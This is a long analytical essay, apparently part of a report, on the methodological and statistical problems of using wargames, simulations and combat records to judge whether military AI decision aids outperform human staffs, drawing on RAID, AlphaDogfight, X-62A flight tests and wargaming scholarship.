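With four crews, collecting ten times as many plans would add almost no information, and no number of plans could provide more information than 20 independent ones. Spreading the original 100 plans over ten crews would double the information they provide.

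The right unit to count depends on the claim. Reddie (2024) treats wargame data much like survey data and lists several possible units, including the whole game, one player's part in a game, and one player's part in a single round. Rounds are the most numerous, but a player's bluff in round three affects what everyone does in round four. An analyst who treats the rounds as independent will report far more certainty than the data support.

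This also affects the RAID results. The program's log contained estimated positions for every minute, but they came from only 10 to 15 games with RAID in each series, and an estimate at 10:15 closely resembles one at 10:14. Even the 18 pairs in the first two experiments may not have been fully independent. The commanders rotated, so some may have played in several pairs, and a commander who worked unusually well with RAID would have raised its score each time.

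### How many games are enough

Organizers would need about 77 pairs of games to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of 3.2 points. This assumes the customary 5 percent significance threshold and a standard deviation of 10 points for the differences within pairs. With nine pairs, the chance was only about one in seven.

A small experiment that finds a significant difference will probably exaggerate it. With nine pairs and the same scatter, only a gap of at least 7.7 points would count as significant. If the true gap is 3.2, every significant result in the aid's favor will be more than double the true gap. Readers who see only these results will greatly overestimate how much the aid helps.

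Seventy-seven pairs means 154 games. At 20 to 30 games per series, RAID's organizers would have needed five to eight series, which would have taken two to four years at their usual pace. They would also have had to freeze the software throughout, though the program's purpose was to improve it.

Most organizers can run far fewer games. According to CNA, five repetitions are hard to achieve in most experiments where two live forces fight each other. Winning all five pairs is fairly strong evidence for an aid, because it would happen by chance only about 3 percent of the time. Winning four of the five is weak evidence, since four or more wins would happen by chance about 19 percent of the time. Five pairs would usually be enough to detect a gap of 20 points, but would almost always miss a gap of 3.2 points.

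According to the guide, planners also start varying the later rounds once they know an event will be repeated. This makes the event more interesting, but the games no longer repeat the same test.

Organizers can learn more from each game by reducing the scatter. Kass suggests training the crews and the opposing force to their best level before the scored games, using experienced data collectors, and comparing results in pairs. Halving the scatter from 10 points to 5 would reduce the number of pairs needed from 77 to about 20. Kass also suggests accepting a 10 percent risk of a false alarm instead of 5 percent. That is reasonable for an early trial if a larger one will follow, but less so for a decision to buy.

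Online games are another way to get more data. Reddie uses SIGNAL, a three-player game about nuclear-armed states that exists both as a board game and online, with built-in data collection. Many more people can play online than around a table. But Reddie lists as open questions how much the medium matters and whether elite players behave like others. A thousand games played by students may give precise results that don't apply to elite players.

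Using many measures in an exercise also makes a chance finding more likely. If an aid makes no difference at all, and the organizers test ten independent measures at the 5 percent level, they have a 40 percent chance of finding at least one significant difference. RAID's organizers guarded against this by setting out their approach before they reported any results. Kott and Ownby (2005), in *Tools for Real-Time Anticipation of Enemy Actions in Tactical Ground Operations*, described how they would score the battles and count wrong predictions.

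Restarting a game after a bad start has a similar effect. If an aided force wins half its games and the organizers replay each loss once, it will win 75 percent of the time when only the final attempt counts. CNA accepts that an experiment sometimes has to restart after an early defeat, but insists that the report treat the first attempt as no less valid than the second. It also warns that the opposing force may stop trying if it expects to replay the battle until it loses.

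Guidance from DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, uses statistical power, confidence and the size of the effect to help determine how much testing is enough. Decision makers can then weigh the cost of more tests against the confidence they want. For a decision aid, a sponsor would first have to say how many points of improvement would justify buying it. If the sponsor says three points and the budget covers five games, the organizers will know before anyone plays that the score can't show whether the aid meets that threshold.

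Such an exercise may still be worth holding for other reasons. Writing for the research organization RAND about experiments at the US Army's National Training Center, Grossman (1995) concluded that statistical problems would limit the value of numbers from a single rotation of troops, but that the experiments could provide important qualitative insights. Five games could show, for example, that crews keep misreading one of the aid's maps.

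## What wargaming scholars say a game can establish

Grossman's contrast between weak numbers and useful insights reflects an old dispute among wargamers. Many hold that a game can reveal possibilities and raise questions but can never prove anything. Others run games as experiments to test hypotheses. If games can't prove anything, then no exercise could show that an AI gives better advice than people, even with more crews, blind graders and a second simulator.

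### Insight, not proof

Rubel (2006), a former naval aviator who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, makes the fullest argument for the first view in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*. He counts knowledge as valid if it matches the world well enough to help solve problems. Some uncertainty, such as whether a missile with a 50% hit rate will strike its target, is no great obstacle to this. But war is also uncertain in a deeper way, because nobody knows all the factors that matter or how they affect each other. Every game leaves some of them out, and its designers may not know which. Its results therefore depend on assumptions that people have to judge for themselves. Rubel calls the knowledge a game produces "indicative", meaning it can point to possibilities and likely causes and effects.

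Rubel also distrusts reports of who won. In a board game at the college, a small Red force crushed a larger Blue fleet because Red rolled a one or a two on a ten-sided die five times in a row, which happens about three times in 10,000. "This is a dice game, not a capabilities game!" a Blue player complained. Playing the game a thousand times would show how rare such a result is, but most organizers run a wargame only once.

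When umpires are free to use their own judgment, they may decide what situation the next move requires and then choose combat results that produce it. Rubel thinks such a game can still expose a flaw in a plan, but cannot show who would win. Adding up results from several games doesn't solve the problem. Suppose ships of the same class sink in two games. In one, the umpires were testing the ships' defenses, while in the other they sank ships to see how headquarters would handle the reports. The total number of sinkings would be meaningless, so Rubel advises analysts to combine the lessons from each game rather than count how often something happened.

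Rubel takes this ranking of uncertainties from John Hanley, an operations researcher and former submarine officer, who argues that computer simulations have the same problem. In *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm*, Hanley (2017) calls both wargames and campaign simulations pseudo-experiments because they test a model instead of the world. Simulations contain human decisions too, but their builders make those decisions in advance. No two battles are the same, so the fact that anyone can rerun a simulation and get the same answer doesn't show that its model resembles a battle, though it may make the simulation look more objective.

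Hanley is right that adding detail to a model does not necessarily make it more accurate, but also cites a rule of thumb that can't be true in general. Under that rule, a simulation with 5,000 random variables, each about 10 percent off, is accurate only to within a factor of about seven. If the answer is a sum of 5,000 similar quantities with independent errors, most of the errors cancel and the total is off by only about 0.14 percent. If the quantities are multiplied instead, the error can be far worse than a factor of seven.

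Hanley has more faith than Rubel in games as predictions. In February 1990, a Navy study group played a game about an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. The game correctly predicted what would drive the Soviet response and showed that the US Navy had too few precision weapons. Iraq invaded Kuwait that August. Such successes are hard to weigh because nobody has counted the games that pointed to events that never happened. Perla and McGrady (2011), in *Why Wargaming Works*, mention a game that the Federal Emergency Management Agency held in July 2004, which did not seem to help the agency respond to Hurricane Katrina a year later.

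Perla and McGrady, both analysts at CNA, care more about how a game affects its players than about prediction. People who read a story believe it for a moment and then discount it, partly because they can't act on it. Players have to act on the story, explain their choices to colleagues and face the results, so they discount it less and remember it more like real experience. The evidence for this is thin. In one experiment, students who had read a suspenseful account of George Washington's election took longer to confirm that he was the first president. Perla and McGrady concede that this doesn't prove much, but say it fits their own experience of games.

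If they are right, a game can make a falsehood as vivid to its players as a truth. In June 2001, former officials played out a smallpox attack on the United States in a game called Dark Winter, with former senator Sam Nunn playing the president. The designers assumed that each case would infect ten other people, a rate Perla and McGrady consider far too high, and this made a catastrophe almost unstoppable. Nunn later told Congress that the game had shown the country to be unprepared. The country may well have been unprepared, but a game with an exaggerated infection rate was poor evidence of it. An officer who watches an AI rescue a losing battle may likewise become convinced that the AI is useful, even if the win was luck.

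Perla has since warned against the saying "We proved that in the wargame." He considers a player's insight subjectively valid if the player believes it enough to act on it, and says others can judge it later by whether events confirm it. This standard may be reasonable for preparing commanders, who have to act on their beliefs anyway, but it is of little use to someone deciding whether to buy software, who needs to know before the war whether the belief is true.

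### Catalogues of failure

Wargamers have also tried to list the ways games go wrong. Starting from failures they remembered, Weuve and colleagues listed 21 kinds, but decided the list lacked a theoretical basis. They then divided a game into ten elements, including the scenario, the database, the players and the audience, and asked how each could fail. They admit that this approach is not strictly scientific.

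The list is useful for checking a trial of AI because it includes things that are easy to overlook, such as the room and the equipment. For example, Rubel describes a faulty display that shows a Red unit far from its true position. A crew using that display would plan against the wrong position, but an aid that takes its data directly from the game's computer would not. The aid would score higher, and an analyst who didn't know about the fault would attribute the higher score to the aid's judgment.

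Weuve and colleagues call a game healthy if it meets its objectives, and they accept that one objective may be to win support for a doctrine. By that definition, a demonstration meant to win support for an AI tool would be healthy if it persuaded its audience, though they warn that a healthy game can have harmful side effects. So a buyer should first ask what the organizers were trying to achieve.

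In *Validity and Utility of Wargaming*, a Military Operations Research Society working group (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) calls a game malign if it appears valid but leads a decision maker into poor decisions. The people responsible may sincerely believe they are right and want to exclude contrary evidence. The group borrows three risk factors from research on scientific fraud: the people who committed it thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expected to reproduce an experiment exactly.

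A trial of an AI tool can easily have all three risk factors. The program's managers expect the tool to work, their careers may depend on it, and nobody plans to run the event again. Downes-Martin and colleagues stress that these factors are a reason to look closely, not proof of deception. They recommend an independent review board and suggest that sponsors play Red and never play Blue or serve as umpires. In a trial of AI, the office that paid for the software would then try to defeat it. One member of the group, Merle Robinson, estimated that checklists and peer review would add about 20 percent to the time and cost of developing a game. That increase seems modest if the result may decide a large purchase.

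### Games as experiments

The experimenters accept many of these criticisms but conclude that wargamers should run their games differently. In *Next-generation wargames* (*Science*, 2018), Andrew Reddie, Bethany Goldblum and four colleagues argued that cheap game software and cloud computing could produce large datasets on human decisions. Other researchers could then analyze the data statistically and replicate the results.

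Reddie and Goldblum later argued in Lawfare that a game played once shows "a" potential future, not the most likely one. A series of games is little better if the organizers change the game each time. Reddie told AFCEA, an association for military communications, that combining a wargame about Vietnam with one about Korea can't yield meaningful conclusions. Rubel illustrates the same problem with the sunken ships, but he would stop counting, whereas Reddie would keep the game the same so that counting makes sense.

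Keeping the game the same also requires better records. Reddie notes that data collection is incidental in many traditional games, and that organizers often treat the design as intellectual property. Outsiders then can't repeat the game. The same could happen with an AI trial if a company keeps the scenario secret to protect its product.

Reddie's team built SIGNAL, the online game about nuclear-armed states, to make such comparisons possible. Lakkaraju and Reddie said in a talk that one of its research questions is how different weapon capabilities affect deterrence. If players with a certain weapon attack more often than similar players without it in an otherwise identical game, the weapon is probably the reason. Replacing the weapon with a decision aid would make this a trial of the aid.

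Political scientists have also adopted wargames as a research method. Erik Lin-Greenberg, Reid Pauly and Jacquelyn Schneider made the case for them in 2022. They think wargames have an advantage over surveys about imaginary crises because players face the consequences of their own decisions, according to a review published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security.

In 2023, Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer published one of the largest studies of this kind, which used a crisis game with 580 players. They varied whether a team had a cyber weapon that could disable the enemy's nuclear command system, and whether its own system was vulnerable to one. Some theories predict that a government that doubts its own system will use its nuclear weapons first, before it loses control of them. The researchers found no such pattern. They saw more danger in teams that had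 the cyber weapon, because confidence in it encouraged aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces.

This finding depends on comparing teams in different conditions, so a single game could not have supported it. But the researchers called their design quasi-experimental, a term for studies in which assignment to conditions is not fully random, so the teams may have differed in other ways. The players also worked in groups, so there were far fewer independent decisions than players. And a real cabinet might not act as these players did.

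In the research society's report, Perla points out that a result may recur in many games because they share an artificial feature. The experimenters can reply that such a feature affects what the result means outside the game, but not whether one group did better in it.

The following year, *Science* printed a reply from RAND researchers, *Applying wargames to real-world policies* (Oberholtzer, Doll and colleagues, 2019), whose title points to the use that sponsors usually have in mind. RAND's games on the defense of the Baltic states show how a finding can gain credibility without thousands of plays. As Bartels described in War on the Rocks, RAND compared games with different players and conditions to understand the problem, and more detailed studies of specific capabilities followed. If an opponent makes a surprising move that works, Bartels suggests looking for signs of it in the real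 opponent's doctrine and past behavior, or asking a wider group of experts. The organizers of an AI trial could treat a surprising plan the same way, and they may learn more by asking engineers whether a missile can do what the plan requires than by playing the plan again.

Bartels (2018) does not think any one kind of game is best. *Building a Pipeline of Wargaming Talent* describes computerized games in which junior personnel explore tactics, map games in which officers develop new concepts, and discussions in which senior leaders consider how a crisis might unfold. Designers need years of work to learn which approach suits which problem. A sponsor who wants to discover how a decision aid might fail needs a different game from one who wants to measure how much it helps, and much of the dispute disappears once the sponsor has decided which to ask for.

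### Whether the objection applies to decision aids

Researchers can use a trial of a decision aid to show simply that crews with the aid did better in a particular game than crews without it. That claim is much smaller than a prediction of war, and it can be true even if the game is nothing like war. For example, a game that leaves out the enemy's morale does so for both groups, and the difference between their scores is still a fact about that game, even if the omission is why the aided crews won.

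Rubel's main premise, that games leave out unknown factors, therefore does not count against the smaller claim, but his other reasons do. A few lucky rolls can decide a single game, and a game can't show which side planned better if its umpires work backward from a desired result. Organizers can deal with both problems by repeating the game and fixing the rules in advance.

Rubel makes an exception for command and control, the work that commanders and their staffs do to direct forces. The ships in a wargame are imaginary, but the staffs really do read reports, argue and issue orders. Data on how they do this can count as experimental evidence, though Rubel would trust data from a single game less than data from many. As an example of repeated play, he cites an experiment at the Naval War College with a simple game called SCUDHunt. Perla and Weuve have written at length about the dangers of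 wargames, yet they used this one as an experiment and, with a third author, reported on it in 2002.

This exception covers much of what a decision aid does. Appleget, Kline and Burks complain that too many officials mistake wargames for computer simulations. They define wargaming by the human decisions in it, which are what an aid is supposed to improve. A game can record facts about real people at work, such as how long a crew took, which options it considered and whether it noticed a fuel shortage. The number of aircraft that survived is a result of the simulation, and Rubel wants analysts to treat such results differently. The times from the DASH events are mostly evidence about how people worked. A report that an AI had won more simulated battles would rest on simulation results and would need more support.

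Even good data on staff work can mislead if the scenario rewards the quality being tested. The Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000 examined whether a computer network for sharing information would help commanders decide faster. The scenario began on the brink of war, and Blue had to act quickly to avoid catastrophic losses. A small cell of experts played the national leadership and, under pressure from the game's directors, quickly approved aggressive action, so Blue struck first and won a decisive victory. The official report praised the speed that the network had made possible.

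Rubel, who observed the game, thought the national leadership's behavior was so unrealistic that it invalidated this praise. Real presidents may take days to authorize a first strike, so a staff that had its plan ready in an hour would spend the rest of that time waiting. A comparison group without the network would not have fixed this, though it might have shown clearly that fast staffs do better when their political leaders approve everything immediately. AI trials that put crews under severe time pressure run the same risk, because speed is the software's greatest strength.

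### What control costs

Repetition and control make a comparison more reliable, but they can take away the freedom that lets a game reveal something unexpected. In the airbase example, suppose 40 crews take part in a tightly scripted trial, and a coin toss decides which crews get the decision aid. All the crews read the same briefing. Whatever they do, a computer gives Red a 20 percent chance of firing its missile at South, and the missile has an even chance of destroying any fighter there. The aid always recommends Plan B, which sends one fighter to South, and the crews with the aid choose that plan. The other crews choose Plan A, which keeps all three fighters at North.

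After 150 minutes, the crews with the aid have an average of 2.9 fighters ready, compared with two for the crews without it. Their risk of losing an aircraft is 10 percent, well below the commander's limit of 25 percent. The trial would show quite convincingly that the aid improved the crews' decisions in this scenario.

A human playing Red without a script notices after a few games that one fighter always lands at South, and then fires every time. Plan B still has more fighters ready than Plan A, 2.5 on average, but the risk of losing an aircraft rises to 50 percent, twice the commander's limit. Plan A is now the better choice. The aid did well in the scripted trial because of a habit that a thinking enemy can exploit, and no number of scripted games would have revealed this.

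A single open-ended game might reveal it but could not measure it, because the missile might miss, Red might not notice the pattern, or the crew might not use the aid. In the research society's report, Vincent Schmidt of the Air Force Research Laboratory describes this problem with large service wargames, in which commanders choose among many weapons and systems. The inventors of a new weapon or system should expect to learn only whether, when and how the commanders used it, and events in the game may prevent its use. The laboratory therefore first tries out new ideas in small games of about 24 people, with narrow scenarios, to find out whether each idea is clear enough for both sides to play it properly. Players often suggest uses that the inventors had not considered.

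Some experimental controls restrict players much more than others. Tossing a coin to decide who gets the aid doesn't restrict them at all. Starting every game from the same position and deciding beforehand how to score it restrict them only a little. Fixed rules restrict them more, because they exclude moves that the rule writers did not think of, and scripting the enemy is the most restrictive. DARPA's RAID experiments kept the less restrictive controls and left Red free to choose its tactics. The main drawback was that results varied more from game to game, which means more games are needed.

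Organizers who can't run that many free games can hold a few first and let Red look for ways to beat the aid. They can then build the most damaging tactic into a scripted trial with new crews. In the airbase example, the script would have Red fire at South every time, and the trial would show how often the crews noticed that the aid's advice had become too risky. The trial would test the aid against a weakness that Red had found, but it would not reveal tactics that nobody tried in the free games.

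### More technology, more rigor?

In *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025), of the Naval War College's wargaming department, dispute some officials' hope that technology will make wargames more scientific. They respond to critics who want algorithms to decide the results of games. A model of a large campaign needs assumptions about thousands of ships, aircraft and other systems, and about how the enemy would use them, and many of these assumptions are hidden in the code. If players know that a program decides the results, they may try to outguess the program instead of the enemy, and commanders may even change war plans to beat an opponent that exists only in software.

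Compton and colleagues would use simulations before a game to work out the odds in common engagements, and during it to calculate which sensors can detect which forces, because that is largely a matter of physics. They would also let AI sort through notes and surveys afterward. The college has since hosted its first conference on AI in wargaming, according to *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* (Wargaming Weekly, 2026).

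Their warning about technology is sound, and it applies to trials of decision aids. Assigning crews to two groups by coin toss makes the groups much more comparable, which a detailed simulation with an impressive display cannot do. But they go too far when they call the search for quantitative rigor in a wargame a basic misunderstanding, like criticizing a historian for not using statistics. Their own college's SCUDHunt experiment produced usable numbers about how people work together. Their point holds for a game about a future war in the Pacific, but not for every simple game that organizers can repeat.

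Others now want AI to play the games. An essay in War on the Rocks presents this as the next step, arguing that players' backgrounds and changing physical and mental states affect their decisions, and that accounting for all this would take more games than even a well-funded organizer could hold with people. In Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), the wargamer James Moorhouse reports that practitioners can already run a scenario thousands of times with different starting conditions, enemy actions and dice rolls. He writes that much of what wargamers call best practice came from having money for only one game. He argues that wargames and experiments become harder to tell apart when repetition costs so little.

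Moorhouse suggests using many quick AI runs to explore the options, then a few well-designed human games to examine the ones that matter most. He warns that AI models give rulings that sound right but are wrong, and that the framing of a question strongly affects their answers.

In a trial of a decision aid, AI players would be most useful in the red cell. They could attack the aid's plans thousands of times and find weaknesses that a few human opponents would miss. Experts could then discard the attacks that work only because of a flaw in the simulation. People still have to play the blue cell, because a human crew might ignore the aid's advice, misread it or follow it when it is wrong. If a thousand simulated crews do better with the aid than without it, this may show only that one program can use another's advice well.

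## Whether a result in a game holds in the world

An exercise with enough crews, fixed rules and blind graders can establish that an AI did better than people in that exercise. A buyer also needs the last of the six premises to hold, that the AI would do better in a war. Exercises leave out much of what makes war hard, and these omissions can hide weaknesses in people as easily as in the software. The omissions alone are therefore not enough reason to dismiss the result, though critics sometimes treat them that way.

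### What the exercise leaves out

Nobody in an exercise expects to die, and few crews play through a third night without sleep. Fear and exhaustion make most people think less clearly but don't affect software, so leaving them out probably makes humans look better against the software than they would in combat. But a tired crew using a decision aid must also catch the software's mistakes. A crew that rejects seven out of ten bad recommendations when rested might reject only two after 40 hours awake. Fatigue can therefore increase both how much an aid helps and how much harm its mistakes do.

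Clean data in a game usually makes the software look better than it would in real operations. A planner who doubts a fuel report can radio the pilot, while many tools can only use the figure in the table. One exception is DARPA's RAID, which located hidden enemy teams more accurately than the staff did, even when the initial reports were incomplete. Deliberately false data is a harder test than incomplete data, because an enemy who learns what the software looks for can fake it.

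An exercise also ends before the enemy has had months to adapt. This probably makes software that only its developers can change look better than it would in a long war, since a human staff can drop a failed tactic overnight. The staff's advantage may be small if the developers work close to the front. At a May 2026 hearing, Lieutenant General Lawrence Ferguson of the Army's special operations forces estimated that five weeks of war with Iran had produced roughly two years of progress, because units could adapt their systems so freely (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the United States Special Operations Command*, 2026).

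The lack of real consequences is the hardest omission to assess. It probably makes players quicker and bolder than real commanders, which helps the humans if the organizers measure speed and hurts them if the organizers penalize escalation.

### When a crude game is good enough

Leaving a real-world condition out of a game matters to the comparison only if it changes which side is better. Suppose an AI scores 80 in a game and a crew scores 60. If real conditions would lower each score by 30 points, the game greatly exaggerates both scores but still ranks the two correctly. The ranking reverses only if the AI's score would fall more than 20 points further than the crew's. Organizers who pay for more realism should spend the money on conditions that might affect one side much more than the other.

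In the airbase example, pencil and paper are enough to compare an AI that recommends Plan B (two fighters to North, one to South) with a crew that recommends Plan C (all three to South). The calculation assumes that refueling takes an hour per fighter. Even if it takes 40 minutes or two hours, Plan B will have its first, second and third fighters ready sooner than Plan C, as long as both ground crews work at the same speed. Adding Red's missiles would widen the gap, because Plan C exposes more aircraft to them.

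The same calculation is misleading if the fuel reports are out of date and the crew recommends Plan A, which sends all three fighters to North. If each fighter has 35 minutes of fuel left, not 50, the one that the AI's plan sends to South runs out five minutes short of the runway. The game still counts three fighters ready after 150 minutes under the AI's plan and two under the crew's. In reality, both plans have two ready, and the AI's plan has lost the third. If the crew chose North because it had asked the pilots about their fuel, the game's scoring penalized it for making a useful check.

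### Role-plays checked against real conflicts

Some evidence on crude games comes from conflicts whose outcomes are known. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared ways of predicting what the parties to real disputes had decided. Participants read a description of a dispute, usually disguised, and a list of possible decisions. Some students picked the decision they thought most likely. Game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, e-mailed their predictions. Other participants, mostly students, each took a role, met the other parties and negotiated, typically for half an hour to an hour. Their group's decision counted as its forecast. In the sessions Green ran, they had name badges and rooms for private talks, but nothing else to make the scene realistic.

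Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, added three disputes to five of the original six. One was a 1975 standoff in which Iraq and Syria massed troops over Euphrates water. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, gave the same eight disputes to experts in fields such as industrial relations and conflict management. The table lists the percentage of correct forecasts in four of the disputes and the average for all eight.

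| Dispute | Guessing | Experts | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists demanding public money | 17 | 10 | 6 | 29 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 73 | 50 | 82 |
| Iraq and Syria | 33 | 50 | 75 | 90 |
| Average of all eight | 28 | 32 | 31 | 62 |

Students using only their own judgment averaged 31 percent, about the same as the experts and the game theorists. The role-players did better than the game theorists in all eight disputes, which would happen by chance about one time in 256. Their most common decision was the right one in seven disputes, compared with three for the game theorists.

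So a cheap game can capture something about conflict that experts miss when they think alone, probably how each side's moves provoke the other. This is also a reason for caution about panels that score a plan by imagining how the enemy would respond, since the experts barely beat guessing at that kind of prediction.

Critics suggested that the original disputes might not suit game theory, so Green chose three new ones of types that game theorists had tried to predict. But few of the game theorists seem to have built a formal model, so the studies tested their intuition more than their theory. The researchers also wrote most of the lists of options after the disputes were over, whereas a real forecaster has to think of the options beforehand. For Iraq and Syria, most of the people who later rated the options thought none fully matched what had happened.

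The sixth original dispute, about a drug company's handling of one of its products, was the only one in which game theorists did better than role-players, by 84 percent to 76. Green left it out of the later average because the company's customers took no part in the decision. That is a fair reason, but the omission removed the game theorists' best result. Including it would raise their average to 37 percent, still far below the role-players' 63 percent.

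Eight disputes are a small sample, and only one came close to war. The role-players also predicted what people would decide, not who would win a battle. The results are a good reason to have people play Red in a trial of AI, but not to trust a simulated casualty count.

### A game played just before a war

One of the closest comparisons between a wargame and real battles comes from Ukraine. In the two weeks before Russia invaded, Marine Corps University held a four-day wargame about such an invasion. In *The Wargame Before the War*, Lacey, Barrick and Barrick (2022), who had run the game and played the two sides, compared it with the first five days of the war.

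The game predicted much of the ground war. Its Russian forces headed for the bend of the Dnieper River, bypassing Kharkiv to the north, and advanced fastest out of Crimea, as the real forces did. The Russian player also held back most of the available firepower, hoping for a quick surrender. Russia did the same in the war, which surprised many observers.

The real air war differed from the one in the game. In the game, Russia aimed every early strike at Ukraine's air force and air defenses, and by the third day it had practically wiped out the air force while losing 30 to 40 aircraft. In reality, Russia launched almost the same number of strikes in the first 24 hours but spread them over a wider range of targets. On the fifth day, Ukraine was reportedly still flying more than 30 sorties a day. Roads and rivers limit where an army can go, so a map game can predict its routes fairly well. But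 the air force's survival depended on which targets Russian commanders chose, and the Americans playing Russia chose better than the real commanders did.

An error like this could reverse a comparison of planners. Suppose an AI and a Ukrainian staff had each planned the country's defense and tested it in this game. A plan that relied on air defenses surviving the first week would have failed, while one that assumed they would be lost would have done well, even though the first plan's assumption was closer to what happened.

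Lacey and his co-authors were judging their own game. They counted events that occurred in play as well as events that the players had only discussed, and four days of discussion can cover many possibilities. They also wrote within a week of the invasion, when they expected the Russian army to learn from the early fighting and renew its advance, but by early April it had withdrawn from the area around Kyiv.

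RAND reviewed its Baltic wargames in *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine* (Gentile, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) and found that the real Russian army was worse equipped and trained than expected and had supply problems from very early in the war. Part of the difference is reasonable, because the games assumed that Russia would prepare more seriously for a war with NATO. But wargame designers often rely on the same estimates as other experts, and the wider expert community had also grossly overestimated Russia's forces, according to *The Russia-Ukraine War*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS.

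### From simulated dogfights to a real jet

Some AI systems are tested on the same task in a simulator and then in reality. The best-known military example is air combat, where the software flies the aircraft itself rather than giving advice. Success there doesn't show that an AI can help a commander choose a plan, but the example does show how a claim can change between the simulator and the field.

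In August 2020 DARPA held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which AI programs from eight teams fought simulated gun duels between F-16 fighters. The winning program, built by Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot five fights to none. It received the exact position and motion of the pilot's jet at all times, while the pilot had to keep sight of the opponent through a virtual-reality headset. The program also made aggressive head-on gun attacks, which Air Force training rules forbid because the jets might collide. It had practiced in simulation, where collisions kill nobody, whereas the pilot had spent years learning to avoid them.

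One omission helped the pilot, who was spared the physical strain of tight turns. Overall, the omissions probably favored the AI, but five fights can't show how much of its lead depended on them.

DARPA and the Air Force then put AI pilots into the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board. AI first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 it flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA reported that its teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, and that the safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights. DARPA did not disclose who won. The flights showed that AI could fly a close dogfight safely, but left open whether it could beat a good pilot in a real aircraft.

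More recent X-62A results are about safety. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes flights in September 2024 that tested software for keeping the jet within set limits, with a human pilot in the loop. The software uses control barrier functions, formulas that reduce how fast an aircraft may approach a limit as it gets closer. For example, a simple rule might let a jet descend at up to 100 meters per second when it is 1,000 meters above its minimum altitude, but at no more than 10 meters per second when it is 100 meters above.

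The software passed all 14 tests, including some in which the pilot tried to break the limits. If the tests had been a random sample of flights, 14 successes would still be consistent with a failure rate of almost one in five. But the tests were probably harder than ordinary flying, which makes the result more impressive.

Organizers testing a decision aid should check whether the information it had in the simulator will be available in the field. They should also check whether the fielded software is the version that won, because a program that needs extensive changes to work in reality also needs a new comparison with people.

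### Aircraft saved over Iran

Officials increasingly cite combat as evidence that military AI works. At the Senate hearing, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, described a tool that a small team built after the war with Iran began. It takes top-secret intelligence about threats, reduces it to the secret level and sends it to aircraft cockpits and to the ground stations that control MQ-9 drones. Conley said this takes two to three seconds from detection, compared with 20 to 30 minutes when people handle every step. He added that data indicated the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" over the previous 60 days.

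Conley did not name the tool. By his description, it delivers warnings and leaves the crew to decide what to do, so it is closer to a fast messaging system than a planning tool. He compared its delivery time with that of the old process, and the advantage is plausible and large. An aircraft flying at 300 kilometers per hour covers 100 to 150 kilometers in the time the old process took, easily enough to enter the range of a missile battery before the warning arrives.

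The claim about saved aircraft needs a different comparison, between losses with the tool and the losses there would have been without it. Conley gave no figure for either. Seck (2026), in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (the US operation against Iran), reported that hostile fire had brought down an F-15E and an A-10 by then. Conley (2026), in *Statement for the Record*, also acknowledged combat losses in a passage about the MQ-9 but didn't say how many.

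Even with complete records of the warnings, the number of aircraft saved would be uncertain. Suppose crews turned away after 200 warnings and lost no aircraft. The tool saved 50 aircraft if one in four of those threats would otherwise have destroyed one, but only two if the rate was one in 100. Crews would remember all 200 as close calls, and outcome bias would make the tool look good each time.

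Comparing losses from month to month would not show whether the tool helped, either. Losses might fall because American strikes had destroyed Iranian missile batteries, or because crews had learned which routes to avoid. Seck reported that the tool had been in use since the first day of the operation. If so, there was no earlier period in the war without the tool to compare with.

A good game can be better evidence of an aid's benefit than combat, because organizers can give the same threats to similar crews with and without the aid's warnings. Losses in combat are real rather than simulated, but combat doesn't provide this comparison.

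Combat is still the best evidence of whether a tool runs on real networks, copes with real data and gets used by frightened, tired people. New software often fails in these ways, and no game can test for them fully. Two days after Conley spoke, Stanley (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee that Operation Epic Fury was proving the power of AI-enabled warfare, and that the question was no longer "whether it works" but how to extend it to more than three million users. Combat use can justify saying that the software works, if that means it functions in a war, but cannot by itself justify the claim that three million people would make better decisions with it than without it.

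### Advice that nobody acts on

A silent trial compares a decision aid with human staff under real conditions. The aid receives live data and records its advice with the time, while the staff work as usual without seeing it. Later, graders score the aid's recommendations and the staff's decisions against what turned out to be true. Hospitals test some medical AI this way before doctors rely on it. The method suits decision aids particularly well because, unlike an AI pilot, they can be tested in the field without anyone's safety depending on them.

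In a hypothetical trial, intelligence officers and a warning tool watch the same area for a month. Analysts later establish that 20 missile batteries were active there. The tool detected 17 of them and raised 60 false alarms. The officers detected 15, usually 25 minutes later than the tool, and raised five false alarms. A commander would learn that the tool is faster and misses slightly fewer batteries, but that more than three-quarters of its warnings are wrong. A count of successes in combat would probably leave out the false alarms, even though they can send aircraft away from missions for no reason.

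Silent trials work best when the aid predicts or identifies something that later becomes known. They work less well when the aid recommends a course of action, because the staff carries out only its own plan. If the aid recommended an attack from the north and the staff attacked from the south, nobody can observe how the enemy would have responded to the northern attack. Graders can check whether the aid's plan was feasible and whether its assumptions about the enemy were correct, preferably before they learn how the battle ended, but they need a simulation or their own judgment to estimate how the plan would have turned out.

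The analysts' list of what was really there may also be incomplete. It could omit a missile battery that never switched on its radar, and a tool that detected the battery would then be marked as raising a false alarm. Because nobody sees the tool's advice during a silent trial, the trial also can't show whether people would have ignored good warnings or followed bad ones.

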